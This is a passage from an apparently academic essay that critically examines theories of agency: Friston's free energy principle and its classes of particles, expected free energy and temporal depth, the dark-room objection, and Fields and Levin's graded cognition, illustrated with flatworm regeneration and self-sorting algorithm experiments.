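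*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) uses "particle" for anything that has internal states behind a blanket, such as a molecule or a mouse. It works with the path-based version of the free energy principle and sorts particles by three distinctions.

Active particles differ from inert ones in having active states. Internal states cannot influence sensory states directly, so the interior of an inert particle cannot affect anything outside.

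A conservative particle is an active particle whose own states are almost free of random noise, so they follow their most likely path. A dissipative particle is subject to noise. Friston and colleagues suggest that all large objects are arguably conservative, because their random fluctuations average out.

A strange particle is a conservative particle whose active states do not directly influence its internal states. Its internal states register an action only through the action's effects on the senses, so the action becomes another hidden cause to infer. The particle's belief then covers actions as well as external states: q(η, a) = p(η, a | s). According to Friston and colleagues, this is the point at which a system looks as if it has agency. In their example, an onlooker sees a fish hunting for food, but on their account the fish believes that it is being carried through the water in a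 way that happens to bring food to its mouth, and its movements make that belief true. Similarly, in one of their simulations, an arm produces something like handwriting because its model predicts that a series of locations will attract the finger in turn, and the joints move to cancel any mismatch with the prediction.

The classification does deal with a simple pendulum. If we describe a pendulum by its angle and its speed, an outside push changes the speed directly, which makes speed a sensory state. The angle influences the speed, which internal states are not allowed to do, so the angle has to count as active. No internal states remain to encode a belief, and the pendulum is not a particle at all. (A finer description that included vibrations inside the bob might change this.)

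Friston and colleagues also claim that their definition of active particles rules out panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere. They argue that no one can ever tell whether an interior that cannot act is inferring anything. But their equations still describe the interior of an inert particle as a Bayesian filter. The definition therefore limits which claims of inference anyone could test, but the description of interiors as inferring still applies as broadly as before.

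A more serious problem is that very simple systems can be strange. In the toy system of the previous section, the internal chemical obeyed dμ/dt = 0.5s − 1.5μ + noise, which does not contain the active state a. If we remove the noise from s, a and μ, the system becomes conservative, and we can recover the whole sensory history from the internal one using s = 2 dμ/dt + 3μ. This gives the one-to-one match that the definition requires. The system is therefore a strange particle, although its four linear equations contain nothing like a plan.

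### Expected free energy

A planner needs a way to compare possible courses of action. Expected free energy provides this by scoring each one by the observations it would probably lead to. Variational free energy cannot, because it scores beliefs against an observation that has already arrived. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) describes the two as complementary: minimising variational free energy makes an agent's beliefs accurate, and minimising expected free energy brings about the outcomes it prefers.

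For a course of action u, the expected free energy is

G(u) = D(p(s | u) ‖ p(s)) + average of −log p(s | η, u)

Here p(s | u) is the distribution of sensory outcomes that u would lead to, and p(s) is the distribution of outcomes that the agent expects to meet in general. The theory treats p(s) as the agent's preferences. The divergence is the risk, which measures how far the predicted outcomes depart from the preferred ones. The average is the ambiguity, which measures how uncertain the outcome would remain even to someone who knew the hidden states η. We can also write the same quantity as

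G(u) = average of −log p(s) − I(η; s | u)

which is the expected cost minus the expected information gain. The gain is the mutual information between the hidden states and the outcomes of u.

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, use the example of a person who sips her tea to test its temperature. We can attach some invented numbers to it. Suppose the tea is as likely to be scalding as drinkable, and a sip would reveal which. She expects, in general, a pleasant taste with probability 0.6, a burnt tongue with probability 0.1 and no sensation with probability 0.3. In bits, her options score as follows:

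| | Expected cost | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sip the tea | 2.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Leave the cup alone | 1.74 | 0 | 1.74 |

She sips, even though sipping has the higher expected penalty, because she gains 1 bit of information about whether the tea is scalding or drinkable. Once she knows it is scalding, another sip would carry a penalty of 3.32 bits and she would learn nothing, so she leaves the cup alone. If she knows it is drinkable, the penalty is only 0.74 bits and she drinks. An agent that minimises G therefore tends to explore while there is something worth learning, then pursue what it prefers. It also has to plan, at least in a minimal sense, because computing G means predicting the results of options it may never take.

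Friston and colleagues describe a simulation that isolates the exploratory part. An agent had to work out whether a picture showed an upright, inverted or rotated face while seeing only a small piece of it at a time. The modellers gave the agent no preferences among outcomes, so it chose each of eight eye movements purely for the expected information gain. Places it had just looked at lost their value because a second look would have provided little new information.

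The formula supports this behaviour better than the derivation does. A conservative particle's senses are free of noise, so its ambiguity is constant and does not affect which course of action it takes. Friston and colleagues accept that the ambiguity term is redundant for describing such particles. They keep it in applications so that simulated agents seek out unambiguous situations and so behave as conservative particles would. A modeller may have good reasons to do this, but it makes a simulated agent's preference for clear evidence partly a design choice, so we cannot cite that preference as a consequence of persisting.

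The derivation also concerns only which paths are probable. It equates the surprisal of a course of action with its expected free energy, G, so probable paths have low G. But a system can follow such a path without calculating anything, and the four linear equations do not compare options.

### Depth in time

Beni and Friston therefore look for a mark of agency in the generative model. They propose grading goal-directedness by the model's temporal depth, meaning how far it extends into the past and future and, above all, whether it covers the consequences of actions the system might take.

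Beni and Friston start from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who distinguished several meanings of "goal-directed". A cup of tea that cools to room temperature has an end state only because of the laws of thermodynamics. Mayr contrasted such cases with, for example, lionesses that split into two groups so that one can attack while the other cuts off the prey's escape. Beni and Friston say that the free-energy principle can describe the cooling tea too, but that this doesn't require crediting the cup with expectations. They treat evolution the same way. One can describe natural selection as reducing prediction error, but it works on existing organisms and does not consider alternatives in advance. By contrast, a person who adds cool milk to her tea has a model of what the milk will do.

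Beni and Friston express this as a contrast between Markovian processes, whose next step depends only on their present state, and non-Markovian behaviour, which takes account of possible futures. I doubt that this contrast does much to separate agents from other things, because whether a process is Markovian depends on which variables we record. If we record only the temperature at the surface of the tea, the next reading also depends on how hot the middle is, and therefore on the tea's history. Conversely, a person's next action may depend only on her present state if that state includes the plan stored in her brain. The idea that agents represent the results of alternative actions seems much more promising to me, and it does not need this contrast.

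They call temporal depth an operational measure, although they explain it with cases and give no numerical scale. The obvious scale would be the number of seconds or steps ahead that the model predicts, and some machines would score very high on it. Nave describes the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which monitors millions of sensors to hold the transmission lines at 400 kilovolts. It uses forecasts of demand and weather to act before a shortage arises, so its predictions extend much further ahead than any bacterium's.

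Beni and Friston could accept this result, since they intend their measure to cover artefacts as well as organisms. Nave thinks the bacterium has the better claim to agency, because it disintegrates without energy, whereas the centre's copper and silicon would survive a power cut. They disagree about whether foresight is what matters for agency, so a more precise measure of foresight would not resolve the dispute.

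### Why not sit in a dark room?

An agent needs preferences to choose between the futures it foresees, however far ahead it looks. A long-running objection to the free-energy principle concerns where these preferences come from. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that if the aim were really to reduce surprise, the best policy would be to go into a dark room and stay there, because nothing unexpected happens in one.

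*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) concludes that a simulated agent whose preferences favour whatever its own model predicts with most certainty would stay in the part of its environment where it expects least surprise. Adjusting a scaling parameter can prevent this by making the agent choose actions that should improve its model.

The standard reply to the objection is that surprise is always relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of an agent's states, H(S), from their entropy given a particular generative model, H(S | m). Human beings have prior beliefs, some of them products of natural selection, that make low blood sugar and dehydration very surprising, and a long stay in a dark room would lead to both. Other creatures can have different prior beliefs, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment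 systems* notes that a bat might well expect to spend its time in the dark.

This is correct but incomplete, because the tea example depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the drinker instead expects no sensation with probability 0.9, and a pleasant taste or a burnt tongue with probability 0.05 each. Leaving the cup alone then scores 0.15 bits, while sipping scores 3.32 even after we subtract the full bit of information gain, so she never drinks the tea. Curiosity therefore cannot guarantee that an agent will leave the dark room, because a strong enough preference for the dark will outweigh it.

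More recently, Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived the dark-room problem. Seth, Millidge and colleagues replied in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that an agent that minimises expected free energy will take curious actions that lead it out of dark rooms. As the tea example shows, whether it does so depends on its preferences. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark expand on preferences in *Controlled Optimism*, describing goals as predictions to which the system assigns high precision, or confidence. Some of these predictions, such as those about the body's internal balance, are innate, and others come from habit or from parents and peers.

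Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, call replies of this kind an appeal to optimism, since agents supposedly predict full bellies and stable blood sugar and then act to make the predictions true. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects to the word because a creature that seeks out dark rooms would be just as "optimistic", since it too expects to end up in its characteristic states.

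If that is right, the reply will fit any behaviour. We can explain why an animal leaves the dark by saying that its model predicts light, or why it stays by saying that its model predicts darkness. Andrew Sims treats the dark-room problem as several related worries, including whether the theory has any substantive empirical content. Friston's group already treats the principle itself as nearly a tautology, and Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) say in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* that one applies it by specifying preferred states as priors. The resulting model can make risky predictions only if the modeller fixes those preferences independently of the behaviour to be explained, for example from the range of blood sugar in which an animal's cells can function.

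Another difficulty is that p(s), in the derivation, is the probability of the sensory paths that characterise the system, which roughly means how often it undergoes them. A stray dog that goes hungry four days in five would then count as preferring hunger. Van de Cruys and colleagues can avoid this by saying that the dog confidently predicts a full belly whatever its experience has been. But that prediction no longer reflects how the dog usually fares, so we cannot infer the dog's preferences from the fact that it persists in its usual way.

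### Flame, thermostat and bacterium

The table below sets out how I think the criteria apply to three of the test cases.

| | Flame | Thermostat | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has active states | Depends on the boundary | Yes, the heater switch | Yes, the motors |
| Must infer its own actions | No clear answer | Yes, on the strict definition | Only if we ignore noise |
| Needs expected free energy to explain it | No | No | Probably not |
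| Looks ahead | No | No | At most a second or so |

The flame is hard to classify because the hot gas that melts the wax is also in direct contact with the surrounding air. Active states must be free of direct outside influence, so it is not obvious that a flame has any. Friston and colleagues also note in the 2025 work that nobody has established comparable descriptions for certain reaction–diffusion systems, in which substances react as they spread. Flames are of this general type, although the paper does not mention them. The classification therefore neither includes nor excludes the flame. Temporal depth does exclude it, for the same reason it excludes the cooling tea.

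A thermostat that keeps a running average of its sensor's readings, with very little noise, is a strange particle on the strict definition. The average is an internal state, the switch is an active state, and the switch affects the average only by warming the room. Friston and colleagues grant the thermostat a weak sort of sentient behaviour, meaning behaviour that rests on inference, and they say this can be so elementary as to be trivial. The thermostat has no temporal depth, since it only reacts to readings it already has.

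The bacterium fits the strict definition less well than the thermostat because its behaviour is too noisy. Friston and colleagues nevertheless cite chemotaxis, the movement of cells along a chemical gradient, as the largely reflexive behaviour of a conservative particle with a short time horizon. Classifying it this way seems to require averaging over the noise. Beni and Friston similarly list the single cell among systems that may have a hierarchical structure but lack advanced agency.

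So none of these criteria clearly separates the thermostat from the bacterium, although most people would want a line there. A defender could respond that this intuition is mistaken and that a bacterium following a sugar gradient is just a mobile chemical thermostat. That position is consistent, but we can then learn little from the theory about the simplest organisms, where a measure of agency would be most useful.

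### Does the depth belong to the system or the model?

Suppose two observers watch *E. coli* swim. One describes its response to rising sugar as a simple reflex. The other describes the bacterium as a planner that looks one second ahead. It assumes that any trend in the sugar level will continue, predicts the results of running and of tumbling, and chooses the better option. We could tune the two models to predict the same swimming. The bacterium's depth would then be zero under the reflex description and one second under the planner description.

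On an instrumentalist view, the question of which depth is real has no answer, and we should use whichever model is more convenient. Much of what Friston and colleagues wrote in 2022 fits this view. They ask whether free-energy minimisation explains a system's internal dynamics or only describes them. They reply that the internal states lie behind the blanket by construction, so one can say only that the system looks as if it is inferring. They also cite the complete class theorem from statistics. As they state it, any behaviour is optimal under some prior beliefs, whatever the system's preferences. Behaviour alone therefore can't show that a system is not an optimal planner. They also say that whether a thermostat's sentience is weak or strong depends on how another system, such as a person, makes sense of it.

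A realist can reply that experiments can often measure what the formalism treats as hidden. Biologists can measure the signalling proteins inside a bacterium, and Friston and colleagues describe electrophysiology and post-mortem studies as ways to get past the brain's Markov blanket. If the bacterium plans, something inside it should vary with the predicted results of options it does not take, whereas a reflex needs no such internal variable.

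Interventions can also separate model-based action from habit. Suppose we train an animal to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, give it reason to dislike that food. An animal that consults a model of what the lever does should press less at the next opportunity, while one with only a habit should continue until pressing has brought it the food it now dislikes.

A middle position treats depth as a feature of whichever model best accounts for the data. Friston and colleagues suggest using Bayesian model selection on recordings of a system and its surroundings to test their assumptions about noise and coupling, and one could extend the method to depth. Because the method penalises unnecessary complexity, it would favour the reflex model over the planning model if both predicted the swimming equally well, and the bacterium would score zero. The score would still depend on which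 variables the observer recorded and which models were compared, but the observer could no longer choose the depth at will.

Beni and Friston seem to want something like this. They ask for an objective criterion and follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that some patterns in nature deserve more weight than others. But they also warn that Markovian models are idealised and that we can't draw direct conclusions from them about the nature and scope of agency in complex systems. Temporal depth is a feature of such a model, so the warning applies to their own proposal unless the depth the model assigns is supported by experiments on the system's interior or interventions on what its actions lead to.

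## Fields and Levin: agency at every scale

Fields and Levin do not think agency begins at some point between a thermostat and a bacterium. Fields uses a definition under which almost anything that stays distinct from its surroundings is an agent. Levin asks how much agency a given system has and wants to answer this by experiment. Fields's definition and Levin's treatment of agency as a matter of degree rest on different arguments, so one can accept either without the other.

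### Two systems and the bits between them

The definition comes from *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems* (Fields, Friston and colleagues, including Levin, 2021). The classical derivation starts from noisy equations of motion, in which one looks for a Markov blanket. The quantum version starts from an isolated system divided into two parts, A and B.

The joint state of A and B is separable if it factors into one state for A and one for B. Otherwise it is entangled, and measurements on A and B can show correlations that no pair of individual states would produce. Fields and colleagues take separability to be what makes A and B two things rather than one. Separability holds approximately, when the interaction between A and B is weak compared with the interactions inside each, and only for a limited time, because the dynamics of an isolated system tend to entangle its parts.

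While A and B remain separable, their interaction has the form

H = βkT Σ αᵢMᵢ

where the sum has N terms. Each M is a measurement with two possible outcomes, so it works like a yes/no question. The weights α add up to 1, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is temperature. The factor β is at least ln 2, which ensures that each recorded bit costs no less than Landauer's minimum. N is finite because a finite system has limited energy and can make only so many distinctions. In each round of interaction, then, A and B exchange N bits and nothing else. Fields and colleagues picture the boundary as a row of N qubits (two-state quantum objects) that A sets and B reads, and that B then sets and A reads. At body temperature, they estimate, obtaining and recording one bit takes at least about 30 femtoseconds.

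This row of qubits serves as the Markov blanket. It need not be a surface in space, since the derivation uses no assumptions about space. It is also symmetric, because B senses whatever A does to the boundary, and vice versa.

Measurement requires a standard, such as a ruler for measuring length or a direction that counts as "up" for reading a qubit. Physicists call such a standard a reference frame. In quantum theory, a reference frame is itself a physical system, and no finite string of bits describes it completely.

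A and B each have their own frames, which need not agree. Suppose B sets each qubit up or down at random along a vertical axis. If A reads along the same axis, it gets 1 bit per qubit. If A's axis is 60 degrees off, a quarter of the readings are wrong and A gets only 0.19 bits per qubit. At 90 degrees A gets nothing, and the readings look like random noise. Fields and colleagues can therefore drop the classical assumption that noise exists independently of any observer, and instead attribute what looks random to A to its ignorance of B.

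### How little an agent needs

Organisms use the bits on their boundary in different ways. Fields and colleagues divide the bits into those a system observes, those it uses as memory, and the rest, which it never reads but which supply its energy and carry away its waste heat. Their definition of an agent requires only that some such division exists. A nontrivial agent is a system whose internal dynamics break the "swap symmetry" of its boundary, which means that swapping bits can make a difference to the system.

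If a device with two input bits lights a lamp whenever at least one bit is 1, the inputs are interchangeable and the device is a trivial agent. If the lamp depends only on the left bit, swapping the inputs can change whether the lamp lights, so on a literal reading of the definition the device is a nontrivial agent. A thermostat also qualifies, because it responds to heat at its sensor but not at its casing.

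Fields and colleagues call every nontrivial agent a "cognitive" system, and they accept that this supports a panpsychist perspective. They expect the interesting differences to be differences of degree. An electron's internal states, its charge and mass, never change and so cannot implement a choice. The inside of a rock does change, as it absorbs water or its atoms decay, but not in ways that people find interesting. The important difference, on their account, is how far a system spends energy on probing its surroundings in different ways. Their definition does not quantify this.

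It also creates a problem for measuring agency from outside. How A divides up its boundary depends on A's interior, and according to Fields and colleagues, B cannot detect the division. They add that, by a theorem in computer science, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary system implements a given reference frame. We can work out the lamp's wiring by swapping its inputs only because we already know which signals are the inputs and can open the case if necessary. In practice, using the definition to identify agents requires knowledge that the theory does not supply.

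### Why perfect prediction would end the separation

In the quantum version, free energy becomes a prediction error. For each group of bits that A observes, A's model assigns probabilities to what will come next. The error is the distance between these probabilities and those that B's behaviour produces. It arises because A has not learned enough, or because A and B divide up the boundary differently, so that B's behaviour depends on bits that A never reads.

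A can eliminate both only if its reference frames match B's. But no finite description captures a quantum reference frame, so Fields and colleagues conclude that only B's own frame could predict B perfectly. A would need an exact copy of that frame, and quantum theory forbids the exact copying of an unknown state. The remaining possibility is that A and B become entangled, meaning that they no longer have separate states. Fields and colleagues give the example of a photon that an atom absorbs completely, after which the photon no longer exists as a separate thing.

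They conclude that the free-energy principle, taken to its limit, is equivalent to unitarity, the basic axiom of quantum theory that isolated systems conserve information. A classical system that predicted its surroundings perfectly would move in step with them but remain a separate object, whereas a quantum system would merge with them. So anything that persists as an agent must predict its surroundings imperfectly.

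However, zero error does not seem to imply entanglement. Suppose B sets each bit by something equivalent to a fair coin toss. If A's model gives each outcome a probability of one half, it matches B's behaviour exactly. The error as defined is then zero, yet A and B share no quantum state. The argument seems to hold only if A predicts every individual outcome, which is much stricter than getting the probabilities right.

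Some of the consequences are testable. Fields and colleagues predict that cells rely on quantum coherence to process information, and that interacting organisms will show statistical signs of entanglement. They acknowledged in 2021 that these predictions were still largely untested and that nobody had conclusively demonstrated signs of entanglement in a biological system. The work on flatworms and tadpoles below does not depend on these predictions.

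### Moving through spaces of genes and shapes

Because the entry requirement is so low, almost everything depends on how we grade the systems that meet it. Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, propose to grade systems by how well they navigate spaces. They define a space as any collection of states with some notion of distance between them. One such space contains the possible patterns of gene expression in a cell, with an axis for each gene. Another contains the possible shapes of a body, which biologists call morphospace, and a third contains the possible states of its physiology. A cell that changes which genes it uses is moving through the space of gene expression, much as a dog moves across a field.

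Fields and Levin follow the psychologist William James, who defined intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means. In one of their examples, biologists scramble the positions of a tadpole's eyes, jaws and other features, and it still turns into a largely normal frog. The organs take new paths, sometimes overshooting and coming back, rather than just moving their usual distance in their usual direction.

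Another example is the newt's kidney, where several cells normally join to form the wall of each small tube. If biologists enlarge the cells, fewer join up, and the tube keeps its usual diameter. If the cells are very large, a single cell bends round on itself to form a channel of the same diameter.

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) use "goal" in a thin sense, for any end state that a system can reach, at least to some extent, despite obstacles. A candle flame has a goal in this sense, because it regains its shape after a draught. James's requirement of variable means better excludes the flame, which always recovers through the same flow of hot gas, and the thermostat, which has only its heater. The newt's kidney meets this requirement, because it reaches the same diameter through cooperation between cells in one case and the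 bending of a single cell in the other. This might well be the best single observation in favour of the programme.

### Flatworms with two heads

Planarian flatworms regrow missing parts, and a piece cut from the middle of one normally grows a head at one end and a tail at the other. The worm's cells form an electrical network, with a pattern of voltages across the tissue. Fields and Levin report that disturbing this network can permanently change how many heads the tissue regrows, without changing the worm's genes. In other experiments, temporarily disrupting the electrical connections between cells led worms to grow heads like those of other planarian species, with matching brain shapes and stem cell distributions. Those species are separated by 100 to 150 million years of evolution.

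The electrical pattern can differ from the worm's present anatomy. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) describes the pattern as a rewritable memory of how many heads to make if the worm is injured. A one-headed worm may therefore have a pattern for two heads, and only cutting the worm will reveal the difference.

This is good evidence that the tissue stores something like a thermostat setting, and that experimenters can change it without changing the parts. It does not by itself show that the tissue has much flexibility in how it reaches that setting, since a light switch also holds a rewritable state that persists after the push that changed it. The worm is more than a switch because its growth has to assemble a whole head from whatever tissue remains and then stop.

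### Flatworms in barium

Barium blocks the channels through which potassium passes in and out of cells. In a barium solution, a planarian's head quickly degenerates. If the remaining tail stays in the solution, it grows a new head that barium does not harm. Researchers found that only a handful of genes differed in activity between normal and adapted heads.

Fields and Levin think this shows skilled navigation. Planarians do not encounter barium in the wild, so they presumably have not evolved a specific response to it. Their cells also divide too slowly to adapt through random changes and selection, as bacteria might. Yet the worm somehow finds a small set of useful changes among an astronomical number of possible ones. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* likewise describes the worm as traversing the space of gene expression very efficiently.

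Nobody knows how the worm does it. Fields and Levin suggest that the cells may detect the change in voltage across their membranes rather than the barium. Evolution could have provided a general response to such changes, whatever their cause. This is plausible, but it makes the achievement look smaller, because the worm would be choosing among a few ready-made responses rather than searching through all combinations of its genes. Comparing finished heads cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because it doesn't show how many patterns of gene activity the tissue went through before the head was complete.

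### The cognitive light cone

A worm that rebuilds its head is pursuing a goal much larger than any of its cells. Levin (2019) generalises from this in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, defining an individual as whatever can pursue goals at a given scale. Its cognitive light cone is the size, in space and time, of the largest goal it can pursue. (In physics, a light cone contains the events that could receive a signal from a given point or send one to it.) Chis-Ciure and Levin add that the system must reach the goal reliably, despite external obstacles and disturbances to its own parts.

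A single skin cell keeps its own chemistry within limits, so its cognitive light cone is about the size of a cell. The cells of a salamander rebuild an amputated limb and stop when it is complete, so their shared cone is the size of a limb and spans the time the regrowth takes. A person who plants an oak for her grandchildren has a cone that extends beyond her lifetime. The cone captures something that Beni and Friston's temporal depth leaves out, because a system may pursue a goal over weeks without predicting anything weeks ahead.

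The cognitive light cone gives doubtful results as a measure of agency in some simple cases. A bacterium following sugar affects conditions within a tiny distance of itself over a few seconds. A thermostat can regulate a whole room for years, so its cone seems larger in both space and time. Fields and Levin cannot easily reply that the thermostat's goal really belongs to whoever set it, because they want a framework that applies whether a system evolved or was manufactured. The cone also has no rule for converting between distance and time, so it cannot rank a system with a large, brief goal against one with a small, lasting goal.

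When people disagree about how much agency to attribute to a system, Levin's rule is to choose the level that lets an observer predict and control it best. We treat a clock as a mechanism because reasoning with it has no effect, and we train a dog with rewards because rewiring its brain would be impractical. Fields and Levin therefore call statements about goals "engineering claims", to be tested by the progress they bring. They reject Morgan's canon, which says to explain an animal's behaviour by the lowest mental capacity that would account for it. They consider underestimating agency as much of a mistake as overestimating it.

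### Numbers that sort themselves

An unexpected ability in living tissue could always come from a mechanism that nobody has found yet, so Zhang and colleagues looked for unexpected abilities in short computer programs whose every rule is known. They took three textbook methods for sorting a list (bubble, insertion and selection sort), in which a central program normally moves the numbers around. They rewrote each method so that every number, or "cell", follows its own rule for comparing itself with others and swapping places. In the bubble version, for example, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger and with its right neighbour if that neighbour is smaller. They used rows of 100 cells and ran each experiment 100 times.

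They then "froze" some cells so that these could not start a swap and, in some runs, could not be moved by other cells either. The self-sorting versions ended with fewer errors than the conventional ones. With three frozen cells that others could still move, the bubble version left an average of 2.64 cells smaller than their left-hand neighbour, and the selection version left 13.24. When the frozen cells were immovable, the selection version did better, with an average of 2.91 against 5.37 for bubble.

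The main claim concerns what psychologists call delayed gratification. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* illustrates it with a dog that can reach its goal behind a fence only by first moving away from it. James had contrasted such behaviour with magnets, which never go round an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues measured how sorted a row was by the share of cells larger than their left-hand neighbour. Sometimes this share fell before rising again, and they scored each episode by how far the later gain exceeded the loss, relative to the loss. With zero, one, two and three frozen cells, the average score was 0.24, 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 for the bubble version and 1.10, 1.13, 1.15 and 1.19 for insertion. They infer that the cells backtrack more when there are more obstacles, though nothing in the code refers to obstacles. (Selection showed no clear trend.)

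This conclusion depends on how we measure distance from the goal. Swapping the middle pair in the row 3 4 1 2 gives 3 1 4 2. Two cells were larger than their left-hand neighbour before the swap and only one is afterwards, so the row has become less sorted on Zhang and colleagues' measure. But if we count all the pairs that are in the wrong order, adjacent or not, the total falls from four to three, so the row has become more sorted.

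In the bubble and insertion versions, every swap exchanges two neighbours that are out of order, so it reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs in the row by exactly one, even when some cells are frozen. A random row of 100 has 2,475 such pairs on average, and the bubble and insertion arrays needed close to that many swaps, averaging 2,449 and 2,483. By this measure they never move away from the goal, so they are more like James's magnets than the dog.

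Zhang and colleagues also mixed cells that followed different methods in the same row. The rows still sorted themselves, but during sorting, cells with the same method tended to be next to each other. The table shows the highest average share of cells that had the same label as their neighbour. In the controls, each cell had one of two labels, but all cells followed the same rules.

| Mix | Control | Different methods |
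|---|---|---|
| Bubble and insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and selection | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Insertion and selection | 0.57 | 0.69 |

No cell can access another's method, so the clustering is surprising. Zhang and colleagues tested an explanation based on speed. Selection cells need fewer than half as many swaps, so they may reach their positions early and form clusters that last until the slower cells catch up. In another experiment, each value from 1 to 10 occurred ten times, so clusters could survive in a fully sorted row. They did survive in the two mixes that included selection, and Zhang and colleagues accept that differences in efficiency can explain this.

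Under Levin's rule, there is fairly clearly no need to attribute a high level of agency to these arrays, because assuming a low level predicts their behaviour just as well. Nobody predicted the clustering by assuming the cells had an affinity for their own kind. The experimenters noticed it, and the explanation that then survived a test was about speed. The exercise was still worthwhile, because it shows how much can go unnoticed in a program that students have studied for decades.

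### Orders of magnitude

Chis-Ciure and Levin offer a number for comparing systems across different spaces. They define search efficiency as

K = log₁₀(cost of a random walk / cost to the system)

where cost means the work spent in reaching the goal. A score of 2 means that the system reaches its goal a hundred times more cheaply than blind wandering would. They applied the measure to an amoeba moving up a chemical gradient and to planarians regrowing heads in barium. They report savings that range from about two hundred times to a sextillion (10²¹) times, or scores from about 2.3 to 21, and describe their assumptions as conservative.

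The bubble-sorting array is a convenient example because we know it took 2,449 swaps on average to sort. There are 100! ways to arrange 100 different numbers, or about 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷. Shuffling the row at random until it was sorted would take that many attempts on average. If we count each shuffle as only one swap, the array scores log₁₀(9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ / 2,449), or 154.6, which is more than 130 orders of magnitude above the flatworm.

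Now suppose that we describe the same task as a series of small searches. The blind searcher picks numbers at random for the first place until the right one turns up, leaves it there, and moves on to the second place. This takes 100 + 99 + ... + 1 = 5,050 attempts on average, and the array's score falls to 0.3. The array did the same thing in both cases, but the blind searcher now keeps each number it places correctly.

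The flatworm's score depends on the same choice. Suppose the worm must adjust five genes out of 20,000 to survive barium. There are 2.7 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose those five. If its cells draw only on 200 genes that already respond to changes in membrane voltage, as Fields and Levin's suggestion about barium might imply, there are 2.5 × 10⁹ ways. The worm's score would differ by 10 depending on which set of genes we assume its cells are searching, and nobody yet knows which is right.

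Measured efficiency also depends on which steps are counted. Zhang and colleagues found that their self-sorting version of bubble sort was about as efficient as the conventional one when they counted only swaps. When they also counted comparisons, the conventional version needed 1.5 times as many steps.

The measure works much better for comparing two systems on the same task, because the random-walk baseline then cancels out. The selection array took 1,096 swaps on average, so it scores 0.35 more than the bubble array whichever baseline we use. A biologist could compare two strains of worm in barium in the same way, without knowing how large the space of gene expression is. Chis-Ciure and Levin most want to compare an amoeba in a dish with a worm rebuilding its head, but these are different tasks, so their baselines don't cancel out.

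### Who supplies the goals?

All these measures presuppose a goal, and critics object that the observer reads the goal into the system. Levin and his co-authors largely agree. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that a cognitive description is relative to an observer, not a unique truth about the system, and they cite Dennett's view that we treat something as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict it. *Bioelectric networks* compares rating another being's intelligence to taking an IQ test oneself. It suggests that if we could taste our own blood chemistry, the cleverness of the liver and kidneys would seem obvious.

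People may well overlook unfamiliar kinds of intelligence, but this is equally possible for every system, including those with no intelligence, so it isn't evidence for any particular case. The argument that it is useful to describe a system as an agent is stronger, provided that this description is compared with the best available mechanical one. The two-headed flatworms meet this standard fairly well. The idea of a stored target leads researchers to look at the electrical pattern, and changing the pattern changes what grows. But a sceptic could make the same prediction by describing the same network as having several stable states, so the result supports the electrical explanation more clearly than it supports talk of goals.

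Chis-Ciure and Levin also answer three critics, including Fred Adams. Adams argues that cells do not literally remember or decide, because real cognition involves representations, which are about something, present it in a particular way, and can be wrong. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that the flatworm's electrical pattern represents an anatomy that does not yet exist, and that growing tissue makes errors. The claim about errors is the harder one to defend. If someone alters the pattern and the worm grows two heads, one observer may say that the tissue misremembers what a worm looks like, and another that it has acquired a new goal and achieved it. Levin's group usually describes the case in the second way, which implies that the tissue made no error.

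Carrie Figdor objects that biological functions belong to particular evolved structures, so one cannot freely transfer the names of cognitive functions from one lineage to another. The reply is again that such transfers should be judged by whether they lead to new discoveries. The third criticism is empirical. Loy and colleagues reviewed experiments on learning by association in single-celled organisms, such as *E. coli* and *Paramecium*, and found clear limits and a partial failure to replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that this work is difficult and that the field benefits from such corrections, but they remain optimistic. These failures should count heavily under Levin's own rule, because a description has not improved prediction or control if the experiments it suggests don't replicate.

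None of these critics can appeal to an agreed definition of cognition. In *Why can’t we say what cognition is*, Facchin argues that cognitive science cannot currently identify conditions that all cases of cognition meet and nothing else does. This weakens the charge that Levin is misusing the word, but it gives no reason to apply the word more widely.

### Is everything alive, then?

In *Life, its origin, and its distribution*, Fields and Levin (2025) use "agent" for every physical system that remains distinct from its surroundings over some period. They conclude that no sharp line separates the cognitive from the merely physical, or the living from the non-living. The origin of life then becomes partly a question about what kind or level of cognition makes it reasonable to call a system alive. They describe electrons and rocks as negligibly cognitive, cells as significantly cognitive, and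 octopuses, people and ecosystems as more cognitive still, with the degree to be determined by experiment. They note that their view is compatible with radical panpsychism but does not require it, since neither of the results they rely on is a theory of consciousness.

One of these results is the free-energy principle, which Fields and Levin state in a form they call "obviously tautological": whatever stays distinguishable from its environment must behave in a way that keeps it distinguishable. The other is a theorem by the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen. They proved that if events that could have influenced an experimenter do not fully determine what she chooses to measure, then events that could have influenced the measured system do not fully determine its response. Fields and Levin take this to mean that all systems have a minimal degree of autonomy.

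They acknowledge that one could call this randomness instead, but they say that even randomness would be a first step towards agency. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the programme. A radioactive atom decays at a moment that nothing in its past determines, so it should have plenty of this autonomy. A salamander's limb impresses Levin for the opposite reason, that one can predict the result even after changing where the process starts. James's definition requires a fixed goal as well as variable means, and being unpredictable does not help a system have a fixed goal.

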